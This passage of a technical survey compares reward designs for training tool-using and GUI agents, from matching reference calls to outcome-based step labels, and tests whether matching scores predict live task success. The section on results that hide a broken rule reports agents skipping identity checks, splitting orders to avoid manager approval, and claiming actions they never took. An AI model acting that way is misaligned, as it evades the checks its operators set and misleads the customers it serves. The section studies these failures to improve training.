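| The three reference calls, with the look-ups in either order | 1.30 |
| The same, plus a look-up of Ben's contact details | 1.25 |
| The same three calls, then cancelling another of Ben's meetings | 1.25 |
| Reading Bella's calendar instead of Ben's and booking the wrong hour | 1.25 |
| Booking before listing the rooms, with a lucky guess | 1.13 |
| Asking a scheduling tool for a time and room, then booking | 0.70 |

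The reward handles the reordering correctly, but gives the same score to a harmless look-up, a cancelled meeting and a booking at the wrong hour. The last run does what the user asked but earns the least, assuming a missing prerequisite counts as out of order. A larger weight on argument values would penalize the wrong hour more, but Abdelaziz and colleagues report that much higher weights did not bring similar gains in training.

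They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward removed. They tested the model on the multi-turn part of BFCL, on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service tasks, and on T-Eval, which scores skills such as planning separately.

| Reward | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
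| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty from the first extra call | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| No values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

Penalizing every extra call did worse on the first two tests than having no penalty. That is plausible if many extra calls are useful look-ups. The result also counts against exact-order matching, which rejects all extra calls. Removing coverage made less difference than flattening the budget.

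These differences may be mostly noise. When the researchers regenerated the training data with another model, the BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, yet they describe the results as within noise. By that standard, only one change in the BFCL column is larger than noise, and only slightly. None of the variants keeps coverage but ignores order, so the ablation doesn't show whether checking dependencies helps.

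The full method improved all four tested models by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data left three of them below their starting scores. These results suggest that practice in a working environment with a flexible reward works better than copying the reference calls, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the environment and how much from the reward.

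A reward based on dependency order is also only as accurate as its list of dependencies. In this system, a language model checks every pair of tools in a service to determine whether one needs to run before the other. If it misses a dependency, the reward accepts a booking made too early, and if it adds a false one, the reward rejects a valid order. Some dependencies can't be found by comparing tools. Suppose a user wants to move $100 into an account and pay an $80 bill from it. The transfer has to come first if the account holds $50, but the order doesn't matter if it holds $500, even though the tools are the same in both cases.

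### Merging demonstrations into a graph

When several people have recorded the same task, developers can combine their recordings into a graph instead of listing dependencies. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such graphs to test phone agents on requests collected from older adults. For 119 tasks in payment, ride-hailing and other apps, annotators recorded several valid solutions. A program then identified equivalent screens by comparing their layout, key text and components. Each group of equivalent screens became a node, and each recorded action became an arrow from one node to the next. An agent succeeds if its actions follow arrows to the final node and it then declares the task finished. Clicks can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text doesn't have to match exactly.

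A merged graph can accept routes that nobody demonstrated. Suppose one person reaches the flight-search form through the menu and submits it with the Search button, while another opens it by typing its address and submits it with Enter. Both recordings include the form and the results, so merging them at those points gives four working routes. The two new ones are using the menu and then Enter, and typing the address and then pressing the button.

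The same happens with orders. Suppose one person fills in the origin, destination, departure date and return date, and another fills in the destination, origin, return date and departure date. After two steps, both have entered only the two airports, so merging the recordings at that point gives four valid orders. Even with merging, it would take at least 12 well-chosen recordings to cover all 24 orders of the four fields. With seven independent fields, it would take at least 140 recordings to cover all 5,040 orders, which is still far more than most developers would collect for one task.

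The graph also provides the next screen for every recorded action, so an agent can follow any branch without a live app.

The graph must merge the right screens. If the program ignores what users have typed, it treats the empty, half-filled and complete forms as the same node. Filling in a field then leads back to that node, and pressing Search leads to the results, so an agent that presses Search on the empty form follows a valid arrow and can go on to reach the final node. Confirmation screens can cause less obvious mistakes because they can look identical even when the user chose a different recipient two screens earlier. A stricter comparison avoids these errors, but if it counts a new advertisement or a changed clock as a different screen, it will fail to merge matching states and the graph will split into separate recordings.

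Zhan and colleagues use the graphs only for testing. All nine models scored lower on the graph tasks than on another 130 tasks in live apps. The best scores were 31% on the graph tasks and 76% in the live apps. Zhan and colleagues suggest that having to match a recorded arrow may explain part of the gap, but the two groups contain different tasks and apps, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Routes that no demonstration contains

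Even a perfectly merged graph has no arrow for an action that nobody recorded. If an update adds a button for repeating last year's flight search, an agent that uses it leaves the graph at its first step. The same goes for the scheduling tool in the meeting example, which all four matching rules reject. More recordings help only if someone takes the new route. A language-model judge like the one in HATS could credit the new route, but the credit would then depend on the model's judgment instead of a match. This limitation matters most for agents that are better than their demonstrators, because they are more likely to find a shorter route.

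However, a matching reward doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from finding its own routes. Qian and colleagues tested their models on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that typically need more than one search, where only the final answer counts. After training with the graded reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 20.8% to 44.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 69.6% to 72.0%, a gain of three questions, while supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples cut its score to 30.4%. Those examples cover many different tools one turn at a time, so the models had little chance to learn a fixed route. An agent trained repeatedly on the same few apps would have more chance to learn one.

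## The case for labeling steps by their outcome

An outcome label can credit a route that no demonstration contains, such as the scheduling tool in the meeting example, because the label depends only on whether the task can still be finished after a step. Developers find this out by continuing from the step and checking the result.

The usual measure is the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = E[final reward | take action a in situation s, then let agent μ continue]

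E is the average over many continuations, which developers estimate by letting μ continue N times and averaging the final rewards. They can score the demonstrator's action and the agent's alternative the same way, so the demonstration supplies situations worth testing but no longer defines the right answer. If μ completes the flight search six times in ten whether the first entry is the origin or the return date, both actions have a value of 0.6.

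A high value doesn't quite mean that a step is valid. One genuine success proves that the task could still be completed after the action, but a failure proves little, because μ may have made a mistake later. Steps that achieve nothing can also score well. An agent that opens a help page and closes it can still find the flight, so the detour doesn't lower the score unless the reward penalizes length.

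### Continuing from each expert step

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, applied this idea to WebShop, ALFWorld and InterCodeSQL, in which an agent queries a database. They call the method Iterative Step-level Process Refinement (IPR). They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on successful runs by GPT-4 and kept a frozen copy of the result, the scorer, to do the continuing. The system then goes through every expert run step by step:

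1. The agent takes over after the expert's earlier steps, chooses its own action and finishes the task.
2. The scorer continues five times from the expert's action and five times from the agent's. The average final reward is the action's score.
3. If the agent's action scores lower by more than a threshold, and the agent's own run also ended with a lower reward than the expert's, the system records a mistake.

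Each mistake yields a training pair, with the rest of the expert's run preferred over the rest of the agent's. The loss has the same form as in the implicit version of StepAgent. Training also uses pairs of whole runs and ordinary imitation of the expert. The improved agent then produces new pairs for the next round.

Unlike StepAgent, IPR treats an action that differs from the expert's as worse only when it leads to worse results, so an agent that starts the flight form with the return date would normally produce no step pair. But IPR never prefers the agent's action to the expert's, so no step pair reinforces an agent's action when it is the better one. The rejected half of a pair can also contain correct steps that followed the mistake.

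The table gives average rewards, scaled to 100. Step-PPO uses the step scores directly as rewards in PPO, and ETO learns from whole failed runs.

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| PPO, final reward | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
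| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

The best evidence for the step labels comes from removing only the step pairs. The score fell from 71.3 to 66.4 on WebShop, from 61.3 to 58.0 on InterCodeSQL and from 74.7 to 70.2 on the unseen ALFWorld tasks. These gaps are a little uncertain because the researchers report the best round of training, and IPR's WebShop score went from 68.2 to 71.3 and then to 68.1 over its last three rounds. Good labels also don't guarantee good training, since Step-PPO used the same kind of score and did worse than ETO on average. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to instability.

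### The noise in five continuations

Suppose an action really leads to success 60% of the time, and the final reward is 1 or 0. The standard error of an average over five continuations is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points, so two equally good actions can easily score 0.8 and 0.4. The agent's action scores lower than an equally good expert action 37% of the time, and lower by more than 0.5 about 5% of the time.

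The threshold in IPR was 0.5 for ALFWorld, 0.1 for InterCodeSQL and 0.01 for WebShop. For an action to count as a mistake, the agent's own run must also end worse than the expert's. If that run succeeds 60% of the time too, this condition removes 60% of the false alarms. About 2% of equally good actions would then count as mistakes with the ALFWorld threshold, and 15% with either of the others. The 15% figure is only a rough guide, because WebShop and InterCodeSQL give partial rewards, but it is far lower than the 100% under exact matching. The remaining errors all favor the expert's action, because the system never builds a step pair in which that action loses.

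Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 96 continuations per action. For an expert run of ten steps, with two actions to score at each step, that means more than 1,900 continuations instead of 100. Even with five continuations per action, IPR took three times as long to train as ETO. Xiong and colleagues tried to save time by training a model on 70,000 examples to predict the scores. Using these predictions, the agent scored 68.9 on WebShop, between ETO and full IPR.

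When the labels were checked against hand-written rules that score each WebShop page, up to 82% of the pairs were in the right order. But this check used a threshold of 0.35, much higher than the 0.01 used in training, so the training pairs were probably less accurate.

### Useful steps in failed demonstrations

Outcome labels can also apply to the demonstrator. GPT-4 completes only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks, so most of the hard ones have no successful recording. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* that a method like StepAgent, which assumes the expert is always right, isn't viable when the expert often fails. But they found that many failed runs contain good steps.

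The EEF method places the agent at five evenly spaced points in each expert run and lets it try to finish the task from there. If the agent fails from the start but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions in between were probably helpful. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, at least one expert action in between was probably harmful. The agent then learns to imitate the helpful actions and its own successful finish after them. It also learns to recover from harmful actions if any successful run continues from the point where the agent began to fail.

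In one example, a customer wants a black wall lamp for under $100. GPT-3.5 opens the page of a table lamp by mistake, notices the error and goes back to search. An exact-match reward based on this recording would give credit for opening the wrong page. Penalizing the whole run would discourage going back. Going back was worth learning because the agent could complete the task from the start but not from the table lamp's page.

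Lan and colleagues compared EEF with rejection sampling, in which the agent attempts each task from the start and trains on its successes. Both methods began with Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The two WebShop columns differ in the number of expert runs available for training. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science tasks.

| Training | WebShop, 11,338 runs | WebShop, 2,835 runs | ScienceWorld |
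|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all expert runs | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Imitating successful expert runs | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| Rejection sampling, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| EEF, GPT-4 runs | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| EEF, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 runs | 62.0 | 50.0 | (not tested) |

The fairest comparison is between rejection sampling and EEF with GPT-4 runs, since both used six simulations per task in each round. EEF was ahead by about 5 or 6 points in every column. The 62.0% result required 11 simulations per task and extra recordings. Part of the gain may also come from easier starting points rather than better labels. An agent that starts halfway through a hard task is more likely to succeed, so it has more to learn from. Supervised Reinforcement Learning similarly prepared a model for later outcome training.

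A single run from each point is a very noisy test. If the agent's true chance of success is 60% at two neighboring points, it will succeed from the first and fail from the second 24% of the time by luck alone. This noise matters less in EEF than it would in IPR, because EEF never penalizes an action, and a wrong label only changes which successful sequence the agent imitates.

### Combining the final state with matched calls

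For agents that call tools, the outcome is often the final state of a database. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, had language models build 85 simulated services with 842 tools, along with tasks and reference solutions. They argue that neither the reference calls nor the final database can settle whether an agent did a task correctly, since the order of look-ups can vary and so can arguments such as the number of results to display. Their reward therefore combines the two:

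R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length penalizes long runs. The weights α and γ are fixed in advance.

The meeting example shows how the two parts compensate for each other. The next table leaves out the length penalty and assumes R_traj is the share of reference calls the agent made and R_state is 1 or 0. In the last row, the user only asks when Ben is free, and the reference is a single look-up.

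| Agent's run | State only (α = 0) | Both (α = 0.5) | Calls only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three reference calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduling tool, then the same booking | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The reference calls, then cancelling another of Ben's meetings | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Guessing when Ben is free, without reading his calendar | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The database comparison detects the cancelled meeting, which dependency-order matching missed. But it can't detect a missing look-up, because look-ups don't change the database. With equal weights, the run that used the scheduling tool scores higher than the run with the cancelled meeting but lower than the reference route.

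Xu and colleagues tested α at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on BFCL. Combining both parts of the reward worked better than using either alone. Equal weights gave the highest peak, raising the multi-turn score of their 4-billion-parameter model from 33.50% before training to 41.38% after reinforcement learning alone. A peak score partly reflects luck, so the experiment supports using both parts more strongly than it supports any exact weight. On τ²-bench, however, reinforcement learning alone improved the smallest of three models but lowered the scores of the other two.

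### Matched calls and executed calls

*SpaceTools* (Chen, Uy and colleagues, 2025) compares a matching reward with interactive training, in which the agent's calls actually run. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter model, answers questions about images using tools that find objects, outline them or estimate their distance. The matching reward depends on the tool names, the arguments and the final answer, so it needs recorded calls for comparison. In interactive training, the agent receives the output of its calls, and only the final answer determines the reward.

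| Training | RoboSpatial | RefSpatial | Pose | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched calls | 55.14 | 28.16 | 30.89 | 38.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Claude's runs | 59.71 | 24.91 | 32.94 | 39.19 |
| The same, then interactive training | 61.14 | 29.60 | 34.29 | 41.68 |
| Full method | 70.00 | 53.07 | 34.37 | 52.48 |

The full method beat matching by 14.4 points, but most of this gap comes from a second teacher, a model that practiced with a pointing tool. Without that teacher, the lead shrinks to 3.6 points, and interactive training added only 2.5 points to supervised fine-tuning. The second teacher did learn from outcomes, so outcome rewards also contributed indirectly to the larger gap. However, the comparison changes both the reward and whether the agent's tool calls run. An agent can learn how tools behave and fail by running them, whatever the reward, and the experiment doesn't separate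 this benefit from the benefit of rewarding the final answer.

### Returning to the middle of a task

IPR and EEF have to return to the middle of a run repeatedly, and Lan and colleagues assume that they can set the environment to any state. This is possible in WebShop, but not in a real shop after the agent has paid or in an inbox after it has sent a message. Developers could repeat the earlier steps from the start instead, but this works only if the software responds the same way each time.

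Simulated copies avoid the problem. Each EnvFactory service has functions for saving and loading its full state. It also takes the date from that state instead of a real clock, so the same call gives the same result. Building a service took about three minutes of computing time, and 93% of attempts succeeded. Training in these copies carries over to real tools to some extent. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 5.2% of tasks on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers, before training and 13.8% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the copies. Copying an app's screens as well as its data takes more work, and a copy can leave out pop-ups and delays that cause trouble in the real app.

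### The skill of the agent that continues

An action's value also depends on μ. Suppose an agent opens a flight-search form by typing its address, but μ has rarely seen that form and completes the task from there only 20% of the time. All five continuations will fail in 33% of cases, making this valid route look as if it cannot succeed. Xiong and colleagues found that label quality varied with the scorer. On WebShop, Llama-2-13B gave the most accurate labels and was also the strongest of their models after fine-tuning.

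A stronger scorer, however, can rate mistakes too highly because it can repair them. If the agent enters a wrong date, a scorer that checks the form before searching may still succeed 90% of the time, compared with 95% after the right date. Five continuations are too few to reliably detect a difference of 5 points, so the wrong date would often score no lower than the right one.

Supporters can reply that labels should reflect what the agent can do now. A route it can't finish is a bad choice for the moment, even if a better agent could use it. This argument holds only if steps are relabeled as the agent improves. EEF does this, since the current agent runs the simulations in each round. The scorer in IPR stays frozen, so its labels still reflect what the agent could do after the first stage of training.

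### Checkers that accept only one answer

Crediting any route to the right result doesn't help if the checker recognizes only one version of that result. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents from five benchmarks. When the benchmarks' own rules accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one case, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule rejected its answer, Acadia National Park, because the agent wrote a full sentence instead of just the name.

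The next table gives success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, as measured by the experts, the rules and a judge based on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Experts (%) | Rules (%) | GPT-4o judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The rules understate every agent's success, but by different amounts, and they rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The language-model judge errs in the other direction. Across all five benchmarks, it recognized 83.1% of the successes, but 30% of the runs it accepted had failed, and none of the 12 judges in the study had a lower rate. Newer models may well be better judges, but training on these judges' verdicts would have rewarded many failures.

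If a checker misses successes at random, the gap between step labels shrinks but their order stays the same. With the recall of these rules, two actions that lead to success 60% and 20% of the time would score about 34% and 11%, ignoring failures that the rules wrongly accept. The order can reverse if the missed successes mostly follow one of the actions. Suppose Ben is free at both 14:00 and 15:00, and the reference books 15:00. An agent that books 14:00 does what the user asked, but the final database differs from the reference. An equality check would therefore reject every route to the 14:00 booking, which is the original problem with exact matching, moved to the end of the task.

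Developers can write checkers that test whether the outcome meets a condition, such as a booking at any hour when Ben is free. Each task needs one checker instead of an answer key for every step, but someone still has to anticipate all the acceptable results.

### Results that hide a broken rule

A more basic objection is that an agent can reach the right final state improperly. Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before cancelling an order. An agent that skips this check leaves the database in the same state as one that performs it, so continuing from the skipped check still gives a perfect score.

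Training can even teach the agent to skip the identity check. Suppose eight runs are identical except that four confirm the customer's identity and four don't. If the reward depends only on the final state, GRPO gives every run an advantage of 0, so training doesn't reinforce the check. If the reward also includes a length penalty, however small, dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1 to the runs that skip the check and −1 to the runs that perform it.

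Violations of this kind seem to be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It counts a success as corrupt if the agent violated at least one of six requirements, which include following company policy, describing that policy correctly, reporting data accurately and claiming only actions it has taken. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of successes were corrupt. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks and 44% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, but no model exceeded 24% on this measure when corrupt successes were excluded.

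The requirements also cover what the agent told the customer and whether it answered every question, so these figures don't mean that most successes involved a forbidden action. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the tested agents. Cao and colleagues also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark, including task definitions that leave out legitimate paths.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a milder example from τ²-bench. A customer with seven flight reservations wanted to cancel those booked by mistake. The agent cancelled the right two and got full marks. The paper's tool, AgentPex, scored the run 85 out of 100, partly because the agent never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. This check has some value, since a call in a real system can fail without warning. But it came from a plan that a language model predicted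 for the task, not from the airline's written rules, and most of the other violations in the run concerned style and message format.

Demonstrations have an advantage here because they can capture requirements that nobody wrote down. If the demonstrator always confirms the customer's identity, a matching reward gives credit for doing so. In a combined reward like the one in EnvFactory, omitting a call can lose the agent more credit than it saves in length penalty. But matching gives habits, such as the order of two independent look-ups, the same weight as requirements. Demonstrations can also contain rule violations. Xiong and colleagues selected GPT-4's runs by their final reward, so a run that broke a rule but reached the right result would pass the filter.

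Developers can add known requirements to the checker and fail any run that breaks one. Unexpected harm is harder to detect automatically. In experiments by Lù and colleagues, a judge based on GPT-4o mini also checked for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and about 93% of its warnings were false alarms.

### Rewarding approved steps

*MONA* (2025) goes further and argues against training agents on the later results of their actions. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action earns

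r(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training ignores rewards from later steps. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

IPR's step score also estimates an action's future benefit, but bases the estimate on results. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for orders above $500, and a user asks an agent to buy 20 chairs for $900. The agent places two orders of $450. If the checker only counts the chairs, continuing from the first small order will usually succeed, while continuing from a request for approval may fail because the manager doesn't reply in time. The outcome label then favors splitting the order. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing by starting to split the order, because an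 overseer has no reason to rate an unexplained order for ten chairs above a request for approval.

A matching reward on separate logged states is myopic in the same sense, because it scores each action without regard to what follows. In effect, only the demonstrator's action counts as approved. The valid-action sets in LiteGUI are closer to what MONA recommends, because annotators judged whether each action moved the task forward.

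Approval has drawbacks too. An overseer may reject a good shortcut because it is unfamiliar, which brings back the false negatives that outcome labels were meant to remove. An agent can also learn to choose single actions that look better to the overseer than they are. MONA claims that this kind of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits flaws in the reward, is easier to address within one step than across several.

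## Whether matching scores predict finished tasks

A matching score that fails to credit many correct steps could still be useful if agents that match more steps also finish more tasks. Developers would like this to be true because matching tests cost much less to run than live ones. But Sager and colleagues argue that task success should be the standard measure for comparing agents. The support for using matching scores comes from a theorem and from comparisons between matching scores and live success.

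### A lower bound on live success

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent's live success rate J satisfies

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps in a task. M is the matching score, the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action at a logged state, and η is the average probability that it takes a valid alternative there. The agent therefore takes a valid action at a logged state with average probability M + η, and an invalid one with average probability 1 − M − η. C measures how much the states the agent visits differ from the logged ones. It is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of how often the agent is in a given state at a given step to how often that state appears in the logged data.

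The proof uses the fact that a run can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. The chance of this is at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each of the H steps. At each step, that chance is at most C times the chance of an invalid action at the logged states.

Suppose H is 10, C is 1 and the agent matches 90% of steps. If every mismatch is an error, η is 0 and the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, which guarantees nothing. If 80% of the mismatches are valid alternatives, η is 0.08 and the bound is 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8. The matching score is the same in both cases, and η can't be determined from the recordings.

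Even if developers knew η, the bound would give only the worst case. With η at 0, the agent takes an invalid action at one step in ten. If any invalid action makes a ten-step task fail, the share of tasks the agent finishes depends on how those actions are distributed. It finishes 35% (0.9¹⁰) if they occur independently, none if every run contains exactly one, and 90% if they all occur in a tenth of the runs.

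The earlier example of Agents A and B is the one-step case of the theorem, with C equal to 1. M is higher for B than for A (0.4 versus 0.2), but η is much lower (0.1 versus 0.7), so the probability of success falls from 0.9 for A to 0.5 for B. If a task required ten such choices and any wrong choice made the run fail, A would finish 35% of its runs and B only 0.1%.

### Where the bound applies

The theorem assumes that a run without invalid actions succeeds, which isn't always true of real software. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that CAPTCHAs, network delays and differences between machines were among the reasons the same desktop agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. An agent can also run out of steps on a valid but long route.

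A second, more restrictive assumption is that the agent visits only states that appear somewhere in the recordings. The bound can allow for pressing Enter instead of clicking the Search button, because both lead to the same results page. If the agent fills in the return date first, however, it reaches a half-filled form that a top-to-bottom recording doesn't contain, and the bound no longer applies. The bound therefore covers equivalent actions better than different orders or routes. Read strictly, it may not cover even the Enter key, because Yang and colleagues count the agent's history as part of the state.

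Setting C to 1 is also optimistic. Suppose the recordings show a single ten-step task, so each state makes up a tenth of the logged states. An agent that follows the recording is certain to be in the first state at step one, which is 10 times that state's share of the logs. C is then at least 10, and with M + η at 0.98 the bound is −1. For the bound to guarantee 80% success, the agent would have to choose a valid action 99.8% of the time. A small change to the proof brings C back to 1 and preserves the argument, by comparing the recordings with the agent's average over all ten steps instead of with each step separately.

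Yang and colleagues also show that a KL penalty limits C:

C ≤ C_ref + H√(2ε) / ρ

C_ref is the value for the reference model, ε is the largest KL divergence allowed at any state, and ρ is the share of the rarest logged state. With 40,000 distinct logged states, ten-step tasks and ε = 0.02, the added term is 80,000, which makes the limit too loose to be useful in practice.

Real matching scores are also too low for the bound to help. The best GUI-Libra model matches 64.3% of steps when the instruction describes the whole task. Even with C at 1, the bound over the 20 steps allowed on AndroidWorld rises above 0 only if valid alternatives account for at least another 31% of steps. The theorem explains well how a matching score can mislead, but it doesn't predict that the score will track live success, which has to be measured.

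### Evidence from checkpoints

Yang and colleagues saved versions of their 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models at intervals during training and compared each version's matching score on phone steps with its success on AndroidWorld. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely they rank the versions in the same order.

| Checkpoints | Pearson | Spearman |
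|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | (not given) |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trained without it | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Matching scores clearly correlate with live success here, but it is less certain that the KL penalty strengthens the correlation. The reported p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group, which gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of roughly 0.68 to 0.96 with the penalty and 0.15 to 0.87 without it. A standard test of the difference between the two Pearson correlations gives p ≈ 0.11, and even this overstates the evidence because neighboring checkpoints from one training run are not independent. Some of the overall correlation may reflect model size, since the finished 7-billion-parameter model beats the 3-billion-parameter one on both measures.

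For models trained only to locate items on a screen, scores on two tests correlated at about 0.98 without any penalty. That fits the theory, but both tests use logged screens, so the result is not direct evidence about live tasks.

The same researchers published scores for 14 versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, including the untrained one. The correlation between phone-step matching and live success is 0.89 across all 14, but 0.51 across the six versions trained with the matching reward and tested with written reasoning. Six versions are too few for a firm estimate, and with 115 live tasks, chance alone moves a success rate of 20% by about 4 points. Still, the lower correlation is what one would expect if matching is a rough measure that separates an untrained model from a trained one more reliably than it picks the better of two trained ones.

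Removing the written reasoning reveals a larger gap between the percentage of steps matched and the percentage of live tasks completed, as the table shows.

| Version of the 3-billion model | Phone steps, whole-task instruction | Phone steps, single-step instruction | Web steps | AndroidWorld, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 44.5 | 75.4 | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| The same model, tested without reasoning | 42.7 | 75.6 | 37.1 | 8.7 |
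| Both stages | 55.8 | 89.5 | 42.7 | 25.2 |
| Both stages, trained and tested without reasoning | 48.7 | 85.2 | 43.4 | 12.2 |

Without reasoning, the supervised model matched more web steps and about as many phone steps, but completed a third fewer live tasks. For the model trained with both stages, removing reasoning halved live success while slightly raising the web score. One likely reason is that the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes in a matching test, and reasoning may matter most during recovery.

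### Evidence from different models

Developers also use matching scores to compare models trained in very different ways. Yang and colleagues tested many models on both logged steps and live tasks. In the next table, the GPT models use a second model to locate their clicks. The last column gives the success rate on real websites, averaged over two language-model judges.

| Agent | Phone steps matched (%) | AndroidWorld (%) | Web steps matched (%) | Live websites (%) |
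|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 42.6 | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.0 | 29.6 | 44.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.8 | 34.8 | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| GUI-Libra, 3 billion | 57.3 | 25.2 | 42.7 | 21.3 |
| GUI-Libra, 8 billion | 64.3 | 42.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 |

Among the 13 single-model agents with both a matching score and a live score on phone tasks, the correlation between the two scores is 0.87. A developer could use the matching scores alone to make a fair guess at which of these models would do well live.

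Guesses about finished tasks based on matching scores would be worse for the GPT agents. GPT-4o and the smaller GUI-Libra model match almost the same share of phone steps, but GPT-4o completes 42.6% of live tasks and GUI-Libra 25.2%. On the web, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's matching score is 8.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but it completes far fewer tasks. All four GPT agents tested on AndroidWorld score 5 to 14 percentage points above a straight line fitted to the 13 single models.

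False negatives would produce this pattern. The GUI-Libra models learned from recordings in the same collections as the test steps, so they may share more of the demonstrators' habits, while a GPT agent may more often choose a valid alternative. But the GPT agents may just be better at recovering from mistakes, and the scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Live scores also contain errors. One judge accepted 19.3% of the larger GUI-Libra model's runs on real websites, and the other accepted 36.7%. But both judges ranked GPT-4o well above Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so that reversal doesn't depend on which judge is used.

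### A test that accepts several actions

AgentNetBench should produce fewer false negatives because it accepts several actions as correct at each step. Wang and colleagues kept its 100 Windows and macOS desktop tasks out of their training data. They built it as a substitute for live tests that needs fewer resources, and they report that its rankings generally agree with those from live tests. Five models have scores on both AgentNetBench and OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the live OSWorld tasks.

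| Model | AgentNetBench, all steps (%) | AgentNetBench, ending the task (%) | Live, up to 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 41.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 50.5 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1 | 80.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 44.3 | 26.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 55.7 | 34.8 |

The rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI's agent and OpenCUA-7B. Wang and colleagues explain that their models have an advantage on AgentNetBench because they trained on similar tasks with the same set of actions. OpenAI's agent was also much better at recognizing when a task was finished. Each recording ends only once, and recordings in the full collection average 18.6 steps, so recognizing the end affects about 5% of a score averaged over steps. In a live run, stopping too early can make the task fail even if every earlier step was correct.

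Matching scores rank models much more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and OpenAI's agent differ by only 6 points on AgentNetBench, but by a factor of six in live success. Averaging over steps also hides which steps matter. Wang and colleagues note that forgetting to click "Save" can turn an otherwise correct run into a failure. On a 20-step task, that mistake lowers the matching score by 5 points and live success from 1 to 0.

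This comparison doesn't show how much the extra accepted actions help. To find out, developers could score the same answers twice, once against all the accepted actions and once against only the recorded one, and see which score predicts live success better. The live tasks also run on Ubuntu, so some disagreement may come from the change in operating system.

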